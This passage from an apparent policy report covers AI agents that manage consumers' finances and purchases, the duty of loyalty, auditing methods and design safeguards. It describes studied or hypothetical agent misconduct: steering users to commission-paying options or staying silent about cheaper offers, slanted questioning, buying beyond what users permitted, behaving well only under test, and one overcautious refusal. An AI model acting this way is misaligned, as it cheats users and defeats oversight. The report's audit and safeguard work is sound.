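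Financial firms face a higher standard. The FCA's Consumer Duty requires them to avoid causing foreseeable harm, give customers the information they need and support them in pursuing their financial objectives. *Our approach to Agentic AI* (FCA, 2026) extends the regulator's expectations to technology providers and social media platforms that offer agents in financial services. A firm and its senior managers remain responsible even if another company built the AI (Albu, *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, 2026).

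Whether a company like Meta comes under the Consumer Duty depends on what its agent does. The FCA is mainly concerned about agents that do more than give information, such as those that move money, arrange loans or make investment decisions. A provider may need authorisation for payment services, financial advice or credit broking, and can't avoid this by calling itself a technology company. Parliament decides which activities need authorisation, and the FCA admits that working out whether a provider needs it can be complex. An agent could therefore owe the couple a stricter duty when it moves their savings than when it cancels their streaming service.

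In the United States, the FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices. Its cases against AI companies in 2024 mostly concerned exaggerated claims, such as those of DoNotPay, which advertised an AI lawyer. Genasci Smith and colleagues think the FTC could treat hidden self-preference as unfair, but the FTC has not yet made clear which practices by agents would qualify. FTC guidelines require people who endorse a product to disclose connections that might affect their credibility. It is unclear how the guidelines would apply to an agent that buys a product without recommending it to anyone.

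European law covers parts of the problem. The EU's Digital Markets Act forbids certain very large platforms from favouring their own products, but it doesn't cover a small provider that takes commission from an unrelated bank. The EU's AI Act regulates systems by their intended use and concentrates on a list of high-risk ones. Genasci Smith and colleagues note that an agent that prefers products paying commission can cause harm outside these categories.

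### How well existing duties have worked

SoFi Wealth owed its clients a duty of loyalty but still put them into its parent's new funds, and the penalty came to only about $15 per account. Suppose steering earns a provider $40 per user and a regulator has a one-in-ten chance of finding out. The penalty would have to exceed $400 per user to make steering unprofitable on average. If the chance were one in fifty, it would have to exceed $2,000.

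The duty may still deter breaches despite these cases. Regulators publish the breaches they catch, but no one records how often advisers turn down a commission for fear of a lawsuit. The duty also gave the SEC grounds to charge SoFi Wealth with a fiduciary breach. Without it, the company's clients would have had to rely on whatever the company had told them.

American workplace pensions suggest how the model that Genasci Smith and colleagues prefer could fail. ERISA had governed these plans for decades when Pool, Sialm and Stefanescu found that investment companies were slower to remove their own weak funds from the menu than other companies' funds. ERISA's duties depend on the functions a company performs, so a company that only supplies a list for the employer to choose from may escape them. The provider of an agent could similarly argue that it only supplies a tool and that the user made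 the choice by setting the mandate.

Providers would also have to meet a duty of loyalty using software that, as Wu and colleagues found, doesn't always follow an instruction to put the customer first. Warner's draft would require providers to take "reasonable measures" to ensure that their agents comply. Adding a sentence about loyalty to the agent's instructions should not count as a reasonable measure if an inexpensive test would have shown that the sentence didn't work.

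### Objections to a duty of loyalty

A company that owes loyalty to its users also has shareholders who expect it to make money. The conflict is sharpest for a company like Amazon, whose agent would sometimes have to send a customer to a cheaper shop. The better the agent served its users, the more sales Amazon would lose. It is reasonable to doubt that managers would ever enforce such a duty against their own business.

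Genasci Smith and colleagues reply that hospitals and financial firms already face this conflict, and that their duties to patients and clients sometimes override those to shareholders. This is a good answer to the claim that the two duties can't coexist in law, but it is less reassuring about how firms will behave, since Schwab was a financial firm too. The Stanford proposal's narrow scope helps. Amazon could still promote its own products on its website, as any shop does, and would have to be impartial only where a customer had asked its agent to choose.

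Critics can also object that the standards are vague. Warner's draft prohibits an agent from causing "any reasonably foreseeable harm", but anyone who invests in shares can foresee that they will sometimes lose money. Its duties can conflict. If a gambler tells an agent to move savings to a betting account, obeying causes foreseeable harm and refusing goes against the user's directions. The draft doesn't rank these duties, and the gambler can't waive either.

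The law of human agents also relies on general standards, which courts have made more precise one case at a time. That takes longer with software that changes every few months. The draft therefore directs the FTC to issue detailed regulations within a year of enactment, and allows independent bodies to publish standards and certify agents against them. A rule barring agents from passing over a better account because of a commission would be much easier to apply than a general ban on foreseeable harm.

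Another objection is that a duty of loyalty would end agents that are free to use. Davis Wright Tremaine expects Warner's bill to push providers away from advertising and towards subscriptions, flat fees and similar arrangements. People with little money could lose most. Someone with $1,000 in an account that pays 1.0% gains $26 a year if a free agent moves it to the partner bank at 3.6%. An agent that charges $60 a year and finds 4.2% leaves the same person $28 a year worse off than if they had left the money where it was.

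A fee that depends on the balance largely solves this problem. At Rivo's rate of 0.6% a year, the small saver would pay $6 and keep $26 of the extra interest, the same as with the free agent. But $6 might not cover the provider's costs, and people often don't sign up when there is a fee. Even so, people with larger balances already pay for a "free" agent through the interest they lose.

The hardest objection to answer is that the duty would be difficult to enforce. If an agent's steering costs the couple $120 a year, they are unlikely to notice, and no lawyer would take the case if they did. Across 100,000 such users, the loss would be $12 million a year, enough to pay for a lawsuit, but somebody would first have to discover the pattern. Genasci Smith and colleagues accept that private lawsuits would not be enough, even if the law allowed them. They propose that companies report serious incidents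 to the FTC, including unauthorised actions and financial damage. This would reveal many errors, but a provider that has steered its users on purpose is unlikely to report itself.

Warner's draft gives users no right to sue. They could complain to the FTC, which could remove a provider from its register or seek fines for which each affected user counts as a separate violation. This solves the problem of small losses, because 100,000 affected users would mean 100,000 violations, but not the problem of hidden losses. The draft also attributes an agent's violations to its provider for these purposes only if they form "a pattern or practice", so the FTC would need evidence from many users whose agents may each have behaved differently.

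### Whether an agent can be disloyal by doing nothing

Suppose the couple's agent lets their home insurance renew at $400 and never mentions it. A policy with the same cover was available for $330, and their insurer pays the agent's provider $15 for each renewal. The provider's best defence is that the agent did nothing, and that the policy renewed under the insurer's contract, as it would have without an agent.

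That defence would be good for a stranger, who has no general duty to save other people money. It is much weaker for someone who has agreed to look after another person's insurance. A neighbour who agreed to do this, found a cheaper policy and kept quiet in return for $15 would be disloyal, even without signing or sending anything. Whether an agent is disloyal therefore depends on whether the renewal fell within its mandate and why it did not act.

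| What happened before the policy renewed | Probable breach |
|---|---|
| The couple gave the agent no authority over insurance | None, though it should have passed on a renewal notice it had seen |
| The agent compared policies and found nothing better | None |
| The agent never compared policies | Care |
| The agent found the $330 policy, asked the couple in good time and got no reply | None, if it had no authority to switch without an answer |
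| The agent found the $330 policy and kept quiet because of the $15 | Loyalty |

The agent in the fourth row did the right thing, because leaving a house uninsured is far worse than overpaying by $70. But it might still have breached its duty of care if it had sent only one message, the night before the renewal.

A provider could also make the decision long before any policy comes up for renewal. For example, it might program its agents never to look for a new insurer unless the user asks, because it earns money from renewals. No agent then finds the cheaper policy or conceals it, and each case looks like the third row. The provider was disloyal when it chose the rule, so a duty that applied only to how the agent handles a particular policy would not cover it. The Stanford proposal suits this case better because it places the duty on the companies that design and run the agent.

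Warner's draft is less clear about inaction. It prohibits an agent from managing a user's decisions disloyally, but a provider could argue that an agent that leaves a contract alone isn't managing anything. The requirement to act with the care of a prudent person gives the couple a better argument, since a prudent person asked to look after insurance would check the renewal price. But the draft requires records only of "actions taken on the user's behalf". An agent that let the policy renew might have nothing to record, so the couple could ask for its records and receive nothing about the renewal.

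The Stanford requirement of consent for high-stakes acts could make silent renewals more common. If insurance counts as high-stakes, the agent needs the couple's consent to switch them to the $330 policy but not to let the $400 one renew. If they are on holiday and don't answer, they stay with the $400 insurer. Lawmakers could correct this by requiring the agent to ask about costly renewals too, or by letting the couple agree in advance to any switch that keeps their cover and saves them more than, say, $50.

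## Testing whether an agent is loyal

Anyone who accuses a provider of steering a couple's insurance renewal has to show that the provider's commercial interest changed the agent's choice and that the couple was worse off as a result. An agent that chooses the wrong policy because it misread a quote isn't steering, and one that chooses a policy because it pays a commission does the couple no harm if the alternative was identical and had the same price.

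The agent's records may show that it compared two policies and kept the old one, but they can't show whether the insurer's payment caused that choice, because they don't record what the agent would have done without the payment.

### A paired test for home insurance

A *paired test* provides this comparison by running an agent twice on the same task with only the commercial incentive changed. For an agent that handles renewals, it could work like this:

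1. Invent a household with a fixed home, claims history and set of instructions. Its policy renews in three weeks at $400.
2. Fix the offers. A rival sells the same cover for $330, and the agent has authority to switch.
3. Run the agent with the insurer's usual $15 commission for each renewal in place, and record whether the old policy renews.
4. Reset everything, including the agent's memory, remove the commission and run the agent again.
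5. Repeat with many households, changing which condition comes first, because a language model can choose differently in identical circumstances.
6. Compare how often the old policy renewed in each condition, and multiply the difference by what a bad renewal costs.

Suppose an auditor does 200 runs in each condition. The old policy renews in 84 runs with the commission (42%) and in 50 without it (25%). The 25% is the agent's ordinary error rate, so the commission accounts for only the other 17 percentage points. The usual 95% margin of error is:

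1.96 × √(0.42 × 0.58 ÷ 200 + 0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.09

The true effect is therefore plausibly between 8 and 26 percentage points. Each bad renewal costs $70, so the steering costs users about $12 per renewal on average (0.17 × 70), with a range of roughly $6 to $18.

With only 20 runs in each condition, the margin would be 29 points, and the same percentages could easily be due to chance. Narrowing it to 3 points would take more than 1,800 runs in each condition. Slight steering is therefore hard to detect, even though an effect of 2 points would cost a million users $1.4 million a year. The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. If the auditor used each of ten households twenty times, the true margin would probably be wider, because runs for the same household tend to be similar.

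An outsider usually can't switch the commission off, so they have to look for patterns in what the agent recommends. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, found that models asked to recommend a coding agent tended to recommend their own maker's product. Claude models tended to recommend Claude Code, for example, and OpenAI's models Codex, though some GPT models recommended Claude. The companies may have built in this preference, or the models may have learned more about their makers' products in training.

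### Randomised shop pages

Researchers who can't change an agent's incentives can instead change the shop it visits. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built ACES, which shows agents a mock shop page with eight products of the same kind. For each trial, ACES shuffles the products, varies their prices, ratings and review counts, and attaches labels at random. Between one and four products get a "Sponsored" label, and another gets "Overall Pick", an endorsement from the shop. Because the labels are random, any consistent difference in how often agents buy labelled and unlabelled products must come from the labels.

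The researchers then estimated how much each feature multiplies a product's odds of selection. For Claude Sonnet 4, the "Overall Pick" label multiplied the odds by 2.9. A product with a 10% chance of selection has odds of 1 to 9, so the label raises its odds to 2.9 to 9, a chance of about 24%.

| Change to a product with a 10% chance | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
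| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

Position also affected the agents' choices. Claude Sonnet 4 was about five times as likely to choose a product in the middle of the top row as the same product in the bottom right corner. Telling the agents to ignore position didn't remove such effects, and neither did replacing the page with a plain text list. When the researchers also told them to prioritize price, the shop's endorsement had much less influence.

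All three models were less likely to choose sponsored products, but this doesn't show that they would resist a commission. An agent can see from the label that a seller has paid for attention, while a commission paid to the agent's provider may not appear on the page. Most models in the flight test by Wu and colleagues favoured sponsors once their operator encouraged it. ACES also measures influence better than loss, because most of its pages, unlike the shops in *CAVEAT*, have no single right answer.

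During the research, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final one. The preview was slightly less likely to pick products from the top row, while the final version was more likely to. The best-selling office lamp and toilet paper changed, and one fitness watch lost about 25 percentage points of market share, although the products were the same. Behaviour can also change without a new version. When Allouah and colleagues repeated their tests after about seven weeks, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 had barely changed, but Gemini 2.5 Flash had become more likely to pick from the top row. These models are now old, so the exact figures matter less than the finding that an audit can go out of date within weeks.

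How much reasoning an agent is set to use can also affect its choices. In 7,000 shopping sessions with five models, Wadi and Ma found that a product's position affected the final choice mainly when the models used little reasoning. An audit of an agent on its highest reasoning setting is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave on the cheaper setting that a provider may use for its customers.

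### Benchmarks for loyalty

SovereignPA-Bench, Liu's set of simulated bookings and cancellations, has right answers because the user tells the agent to buy the cheapest option that meets certain requirements. It contains 192 booking situations, such as finding a hotel or renters insurance. Each runs once in a plain version and nine more times with one thing changed, such as a pre-ticked extra or a sponsored label. To succeed, an agent must make the right choice, stay within its authority, share only the personal details that the service needs, get consent where the user has asked for it, and report honestly.

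Success rates for the 17 models ranged from 2% to 82%. A simple rule-based program reached 100%, so the tasks were possible. The more successful models generally asked fewer unnecessary questions, which suggests that an agent can be faithful without pestering its user.

A sponsored label and a place at the top of the results raised purchases of the promoted option only from 11% to 12%. But forms that asked for too much information raised the share of runs in which the agent gave away an unnecessary personal detail from 2.4% to 58%.

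Pre-ticked extras made no difference to the overall success rate because two opposite effects cancelled out. When users didn't want the extra, agents bought it in 11.3% of bookings if the box was pre-ticked and in none if it was empty. When users did want it, pre-ticking the box cut the share of agents that forgot it from 40% to 22%. An auditor who looked only at the overall rate would wrongly conclude that the seller's default had no influence.

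The wording of the mandate also changed the results. When users had ruled out special offers in advance, none of 1,343 obstructed cancellations ended with the agent accepting a discount or a pause. When the mandate left this out, 168 did, nearly all of them involving three models. A model's good score therefore applies to the instructions it was tested with, and may not hold for someone who just types "please cancel".

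SovereignPA-Bench tests whether agents resist other companies' websites. None of its agents has a provider that earns commission, so an agent could get a perfect score and still favour its provider's partners elsewhere.

Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation, plans to test ways of measuring the duty of loyalty through *Loyal Agents*, a project it runs with partners including Stanford University. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026), a report from the Stanford side, found that the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok did not accept a duty of loyalty. It proposes that companies selling agents write specific duties into their contracts, which would give testers a standard to check the agents against.

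Greenwood wrote a contract of this kind, put its duties into the instructions of GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old OpenAI model, and tested it on 47 scenarios. The model passed all seven business scenarios and 33 of the 40 consumer ones. It failed the other seven consumer scenarios by being too cautious. In one, it told a hungry user that it wasn't authorised to recommend a restaurant.

Only three scenarios tested a conflict over commission. The agent passed all three, but an agent that failed such tests 30% of the time would still pass three in a row about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). An earlier version of the software also counted untested cases as passes. In a scenario meant to check whether the agent disclosed a referral fee, the software had no information that a fee existed, so it detected no payment and recorded a pass. Greenwood has corrected this. The software still scores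 each answer separately, so it can check whether an agent disclosed a commission but not whether the agent would have made the same choice without one. Testing that requires a second run with the commission removed.

### One conversation, two users

The benchmarks can score an agent's choices because the researchers invented the users and know what those users want. An auditor who reads real conversations knows only what the users said, and Li shows how an agent's questions can make their answers misleading.

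In each of Li's simulated cases, an assistant asked the user one question about two products. A separate recommender, which didn't know which product was sponsored, then chose one. After neutral questions, it chose the sponsored product in 40% of 40 cases. The figure stayed at 40% when Li mildly told the assistant that the platform would benefit from a sale, but rose to 70% when Li told the assistant to ask about the sponsored product's strength and leave out the rival's. An AI judge read 20 of these slanted conversations and rated every recommendation consistent with what the user had said, but in five of them the recommendation left the simulated user noticeably worse off.

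One of Li's examples involves two pairs of headphones, each scored out of ten for comfort, battery life and a third quality, which this report calls sound.

| Headphones | Sound | Comfort | Battery | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 6 | 103 |
| B | 4 | 10 | 6 | 114 |

One user puts 68% of the weight on sound and 22% on comfort, another puts 22% on sound and 68% on comfort, and both put 10% on battery life. The assistant asks each user whether comfort or battery life matters more, and both truthfully answer comfort. The recommender picks B for both.

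For the user who cares most about sound, A is worth 0.68 × 0.9 + 0.22 × 0.4 + 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.76. The same calculation for B, with a small deduction for its higher price, gives 0.52. For the user who cares most about comfort, A is worth 0.53 and B 0.80. The recommendation is therefore good for one user and bad for the other, even though their conversations are identical. Reading more conversations like these wouldn't help an auditor tell the two users apart.

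The assistant's question can still reveal the steering. Li's judge also checked whether each question covered the main difference between the products, and it flagged all 20 slanted conversations. An auditor who knew that the headphones differed greatly in sound but not in battery life would wonder why the assistant had asked about battery life. The auditor could also detect the loss by using test users whose preferences were fixed in advance.

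Li invented the shoppers and their preferences, and explicitly called for the harmful questions, so the experiment isn't evidence that real companies do this. The mild instruction had no effect here, but a similarly mild one changed most models' recommendations in the flight test. An auditor therefore can't assume that an agent that resists commercial pressure in one task will resist it in another.

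### What an auditor needs access to

Outsiders have little information for testing an agent's loyalty. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of what developers disclose about prominent agents, found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries.

An auditor would use logs to check which offers an agent fetched and whether its reports were true, and payment records to see which insurers and banks pay the provider. Frequent picks of companies that pay are a reason to investigate, though those companies may also have the best offers. To run a paired test, the auditor needs a working copy of the agent and a way to remove everything that depends on the payments, including ranking rules and hidden instructions.

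Invented users have known preferences, but they can't easily open bank accounts or buy insurance, and an auditor can't take out 400 real policies for a test with 400 runs. The auditor would have to simulate the insurers or stop the agent just before it commits. Real users' accounts would make the test more realistic, but they contain private information and don't show what the agent would have done without commissions. A provider could find out by having its agents ignore commissions for a randomly chosen half of its users for a few months. This would cost the provider only the lost commission and wouldn't disadvantage those users.

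A provider could also build an agent that behaves well only during tests. Volkswagen did something similar with diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and cut pollution during them. Invented households may be easy to recognise because they arrive in large numbers, with new accounts and no ordinary purchases. A language model might also detect a test from artificial details, even if nobody designed it to.

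Auditors can make this harder by building up test accounts slowly and comparing them with real ones. If bad renewals happen in 25% of test households but 42% of similar real households, the test isn't measuring normal behaviour. Some test users should also never open the agent's messages, because a provider that steers only inattentive customers would look honest if every test user read them.

### Finding out what an agent didn't do

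A silent renewal may leave no transaction to sample, so an auditor should start from the user's contracts, list every policy and subscription that renewed, and check what the agent did before each renewal date. Someone also has to save the competing offers at the time, because old quotes may be impossible to recover. In a test, the auditor can plant a better offer and record inaction as an outcome, as in the home insurance example.

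Even a paired test can miss disloyalty when the agent harms users by doing nothing. Suppose the provider has programmed its agent to look for a new insurer only when the user asks. The agent then renews the $400 policy in all 200 runs with the commission and all 200 without it. Removing the commission for a test run doesn't change the rule, so the measured effect is zero even though every user loses $70.

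An auditor looking for this kind of disloyalty would have to examine emails, internal forecasts and rejected designs to learn why the provider chose the rule and what it knew about the cost to users. The case against Schwab relied on the company's own data, which no outside test of its portfolios would have revealed.

### Who should do the testing

The provider can run paired tests more cheaply than anyone else. It can remove the commission, repeat the test thousands of times and check each new model before customers get it. But evidence of steering could reduce its revenue and lead to a fine, so it has good reason to choose easy scenarios or withhold bad results.

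Independent testers are more believable, and they can put rival agents through the same tasks. Allouah and colleagues have published the code for ACES, so others can check and reuse it. But outsiders can rarely see commissions or control which version they are testing. Greenwood couldn't select a dated version of GPT-4o-mini and had to record whichever one OpenAI supplied. Testers may also be only partly independent. Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Visa took part in a workshop for the Loyal Agents project, according to Consumer Reports' *Building Trusted AI Agents for Consumers*. These companies know how agents work, but some would be subject to any resulting test.

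Consumer Reports' *A Trust Governance Layer for AI Agents* describes a discussion of how to create market pressure for loyal agents. Published ratings could help people who compare agents before choosing one, but they would do less for people who use whichever agent came with their phone, unless phone makers or regulators act on the ratings.

Regulators can demand payment records and internal documents, so they are best placed to investigate a rule like "never look for a new insurer". But they are slow. The SEC charged the Schwab companies more than three years after the conduct ended, and an agent's provider might replace the underlying model many times in that period.

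It would be sensible for regulators to require paired tests from providers whenever they make a major change, and for outsiders to repeat a random selection of those tests on the same copy of the agent. A repeat with 200 runs in each condition has a 9-point margin of error, so it would probably expose a provider that reported an effect of 2 percentage points when the true figure was 17, but probably not if the true figure was 6.

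## Design rules for agents that act without asking

Courts and auditors mostly deal with an agent after it has acted. Design rules can prevent some of the damage by limiting what an agent may do, what it does when its user doesn't answer, and how its provider earns money. To help people like the couple, a rule has to work even if they read almost nothing the agent sends them.

### Spending limits, expiry dates and revocation

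A spending limit is most reliable when someone other than the agent enforces it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, lets users sign limits that shops and payment companies must check. Google later donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets login standards.

Suppose the couple want their agent to replace their home insurance while they are away. Going by AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the purchase would work like this:

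1. The agent drafts the limits, such as one payment of at most $350 to any of four named insurers before the old policy renews.
2. A screen that no AI controls shows these limits to the couple, who approve them, for example with a fingerprint. This creates an *open mandate*, a signed permission that doesn't yet name a particular purchase.
3. The agent finds a policy for $330 and signs a *closed mandate* for that policy alone.
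4. The insurer checks the policy, and the payment companies check the amount and the recipient, against the limits the couple signed.
5. The insurer and the payment company send back signed receipts, which can serve with the mandates as evidence in a dispute.

An insurer that doubts whether its policy meets the couple's conditions can require them to come back and confirm.

These checks protect users from an agent that misreads an instruction or is tricked. Language models also stay within a clear limit fairly well on their own. Shimizu and colleagues offered sixteen models an otherwise suitable product priced 20% above the user's stated maximum, and the models almost never bought it. Below the maximum, however, price hardly mattered. Models with permissive instructions bought the product more than 90% of the time, whether it cost 12% or 90% of the maximum.

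A spending limit does little to prevent steering. The agent can buy a partner's policy for $345 when the same cover is available for $330, and the purchase will still pass every check. The agent also drafts the limits, so its provider could propose a list of only partner insurers. If the agent lets the old policy renew, it needs no mandate, because the insurer charges the couple's card under the old contract. Developers can add new kinds of limit to AP2, such as "the same cover as before", but they would have to define that precisely enough for software to check.

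Expiry dates protect users whose wishes have changed. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* recommends that an open mandate last only as long as the agent needs for its task, and sample mandates in the documentation last one hour. An hour is enough to buy shoes, but an agent that handles renewals needs authority for months. A one-year mandate would cover one renewal of most contracts and give the couple a regular chance to reconsider.

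Users also need to be able to withdraw a mandate early. AP2 says that agents should let users manage their active mandates, but it doesn't cover management through a separate wallet or bank app. Someone who no longer trusts an agent might therefore have to rely on that agent to give up its authority. Letting users withdraw a mandate through their bank would be safer, because the bank has no reason to keep the agent operating.

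### Where people want an agent to stop and ask

Shimizu and colleagues asked fifteen people to imagine themselves as particular shoppers, each with a known concern such as narrow shoes. For each of up to 270 possible purchases of clothes or hotel rooms, the participants said whether their agent should buy automatically, confirm first or not buy. The researchers varied the evidence about the shopper's concern, the price, the chance of a refund and a few other details.

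Even when everything was favourable, people allowed an automatic purchase in only 26 of 63 answers and wanted to confirm first in 33. Across all cases, they allowed automatic purchases 50% of the time for hotels and 25% for clothes. They also disagreed a lot with one another, so no single setting would have suited them all.

The models bought without asking far more often than people wanted. They were instructed to complete the purchase and not to bother the user unless necessary. Depending on the model, they bought automatically in 39% to 87% of the cases where a person had withheld permission. They usually bought even when told that the product was a poor match for the shopper's taste. The sample was small and included two of the researchers, but the gap is too wide for that to explain it.

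It is a sensible rule that an agent should ask the user before doing something that is hard to undo, but providers can't leave this to the model's judgement. The models held back from 92% of clothing purchases that the shopper couldn't return when their instructions were cautious, but from 17% when the instructions were the most permissive. The provider usually writes those instructions, so a separate program should block such purchases until the user agrees.

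Shimizu and colleagues tested a check of this kind for missing evidence. Before each purchase, a second, cheaper model judged whether the product information resolved the shopper's concern, and asked for confirmation if the information didn't. This stopped every automatic purchase for which the evidence was missing or contradictory. The check asked for confirmation 181 times, compared with 657 under a rule of always asking. The researchers wrote the product information themselves, so the check may do worse in real shops, where the evidence is often vague.

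An agent can also learn which purchases its user would allow. Given 30 to 40 of a person's own answers, a simple statistical model correctly predicted whether they would allow an automatic purchase in 79% of new cases for the median person. But for the one person who judged all 270 cases, rules learned from clothes were right only about a third of the time for hotels, and vice versa. The couple may happily let an agent book hotels, but that is little guide to what they want it to do with their insurance, so they need a separate mandate for each.

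### Why confirming everything doesn't solve the problem

If people want confirmation so often, an agent could ask before every action. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether such questions protect people by having 113 participants supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

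| How permission worked | Questions per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approve or refuse every action | 18 | 60% |
| An AI reviewer decides when to ask | 10 | 54% |
| Follow the user's own standing rules | 11 | 40% |

People in the third group could set "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending messages, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed the decision. When the agent then asked about unrequested actions, they approved 133 of 199. Some of the approved actions were harmless, like phoning the airport to confirm a flight, but people also approved the lounge pass 61% of the time.

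The group that answered every question blocked the most, which suggests that asking people fewer questions doesn't always make them pay more attention. The comparison is imperfect, because Yan didn't assign everyone in the third group at random and nobody was spending their own money. The session also lasted about 11 minutes, whereas a household agent may run for years. If it asks 25 questions a month and each takes a minute to answer, the couple will spend five hours a year on them. They hired the agent to avoid that work, and will probably start approving requests without thinking or stop replying.

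Agents should ask users only about decisions that involve a large sum or are hard to reverse. If a user never wants an agent to do something, telling it never to do so is a much stronger instruction than telling it to ask first.

### What to do when nobody answers

Every agent that asks questions needs a fallback for when it gets no answer. The table below uses the couple's earlier figures for insurance and savings, and a hypothetical price of $15 a month for their streaming service.

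| Fallback | Home insurance | Streaming service | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew or leave alone | Overpays by $70 | Wastes $15 a month if unwanted | Loses $60 a month |
| Cancel | Leaves the house uninsured | Saves $15 a month; easy to restart | Makes no sense, since the money has to go somewhere |
| Switch | Saves $70 if the cover really is the same | Buys a service nobody asked for | Gains $60 a month |
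| Ask and keep waiting | Same as renewing | Same as renewing | Same as leaving alone |

No single default action is best for streaming, insurance and savings. Cancelling works well for streaming but is dangerous for insurance. Keeping the current arrangement is safe for insurance but expensive for savings.

The right fallback depends on what each mistake costs. Let *p* be the chance that the couple still want the streaming service, and suppose that restarting it is $5 worth of trouble. Renewing wastes 15(1 − *p*) dollars a month on average, and cancelling costs them 5*p*, so cancelling is better whenever *p* is below 75%. If they would also lose an old discount, so that a wrong cancellation costs them $60, the agent should cancel only when *p* is below 20%. The same reasoning almost never favours cancelling home insurance, because the couple could lose their house if the agent is wrong.

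A reasonable agent would renew the insurance unless the couple had agreed in advance to a switch with the same cover. If nobody had watched the streaming service for months, it would cancel the subscription after two unanswered messages. It would move the savings to an account with the same protection and instant access, because the couple could easily move them back. The couple could choose all three fallbacks in a few minutes when they set up the agent, before they had a chance to put off the decision.

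Defaults clearly matter for passive people, since about 97% of the Medicare members whose default plan changed went along with the change. This also makes the default valuable to whoever sets it.

### Rules about the provider's income

A provider that charges its users has less reason to let other companies pay to influence its choices. A fee set as a share of the gain also rewards the provider for finding a better rate, which a percentage of the balance, such as Rivo's fee, does not. In the earlier example of a saver earning 1.0%, a fee of 10% of the extra interest would bring the provider $52 from the partner bank at 3.6% and $64 from the best account at 4.2%. A $40 commission from the partner would make the partner's account the more profitable choice for the provider, so the fee works only if the provider also gives up commissions. With insurance, a fee based on the money saved would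 also reward the provider for choosing policies with less cover.

Capping commissions is probably not enough, since their size made little difference in the flight test. Maier and colleagues confirmed this on GPT-3.5 Turbo, where changing the rate altered how often the model recommended sponsored flights by at most seven percentage points for customers of the same wealth.

Passing commissions on to the user is a better remedy. If the partner bank's $40 went to the saver, the provider would gain nothing by choosing that bank. The saver would have $760 there after a year, still less than the $840 from the best account. Passing on part of the commission also helps. In the earlier example of Inderst and Ottaviani's model, an adviser who kept $10 of the $40 would recommend the sponsored product only if it had at least a 45% chance of being suitable, compared with 30% for an adviser who kept it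 all. The provider would still need another source of income, and sellers could disguise commissions as payments for marketing or data.

Providers should also not be allowed to use their own products as the fallback. This rule would have stopped SoFi Wealth from moving silent clients into its parent's funds, and Schwab from putting their cash in its own bank. Users could still choose such products themselves. But when the provider's product is the best one, users who don't reply would get the second best. The rule would be hardest on a company like Amazon, whose agent would need permission before it treated Amazon as the usual place to reorder washing powder.

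### A comparison that users don't have to request

As the flight test showed, users can sometimes defeat steering by asking for a neutral comparison table. This request cut sponsored recommendations from 47% to 1% on open-weight models, and Maier and colleagues also saw them fall from 53% to zero on two older OpenAI models. Changing the operator's instructions to tell GPT-4o to serve only the customer reduced its rate less, from 45% to 26%.

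The table may not be the only reason the rate fell, because the request also told the models to pick the cheapest acceptable flight. Asking for the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule, without a table, cut the rate to 2% on the open-weight models and 7% on the OpenAI ones. Asking the assistant to act as an independent adviser was much less effective, leaving the rates at 20% and 17%. Most of the improvement seems to have come from giving the models a clear criterion. The models were also given both flights to compare. An agent choosing insurance can't use a table to compare an insurer it never contacted, and "cheapest" is a poor criterion for insurance.

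Maier and colleagues recommend teaching people to ask for such tables, but passive users are unlikely to ask. They would have to suspect that someone was paying for the recommendation and be there when the agent chose.

A rule could instead require providers to have their agents make the comparison every time and record the best option they rejected. For the couple's insurance, the record might read: "Renewed at $400. Best alternative found: $330, same cover. We earn $15 when you renew." It should also list which insurers the agent checked, because otherwise a provider could avoid recording better offers by searching only among its partners. The agent should create an entry even when it does nothing, which AP2's receipts wouldn't do.

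This rule is one of the easiest to follow, because an agent that has compared offers already has the information. The couple may never read the record, but an auditor could check thousands of such records for cases where agents passed over better offers, then use paired tests to find out whether commissions were the cause.

### Agents that users control

A more ambitious approach is to take the agent away from companies with a conflict of interest. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) expect the large internet companies to control most agents unless governments and developers intervene. They propose agents that answer only to their users and run on the user's own device or in an encrypted private cloud. They say this would require public access to computing power and to capable models that those companies don't own.

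Running an agent at home would keep the couple's emails away from advertisers and remove the provider's commission, but it wouldn't remove a preference the model had picked up in training. The couple would also have to install the agent, keep it secure and notice when it stopped working, and people who don't cancel a forgotten subscription are unlikely to do any of that.

A non-profit could run the agent for consumers. Consumer Reports' *Engineering “Loyalty By Design” In Agentic Systems* argues that an agent's loyalty depends on its software and on the organisation behind it, including that organisation's bylaws and how it handles data and payments. *Building Consumer Agency*, also from Consumer Reports, suggests that such agents could look for patterns across many consumers and organise them to act together. An organisation with 50,000 members could tell whether an insurer raises prices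 only for customers who stay, which a single household can't do. Consumer Reports has a stake in the idea because it is investing in research on such agents, and neither essay offers results from a working service. A non-profit would also need money and might be tempted to take it from sellers.

Both kinds of agent would need sellers to give them access. PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026) reports that Meta and Sierra are working on an open standard with Shopify, Stripe, Walmart and others. A common standard could help small providers, who can't negotiate with every shop. But companies that sell to consumers are helping to write it, so it may make buying through an agent much easier than cancelling.

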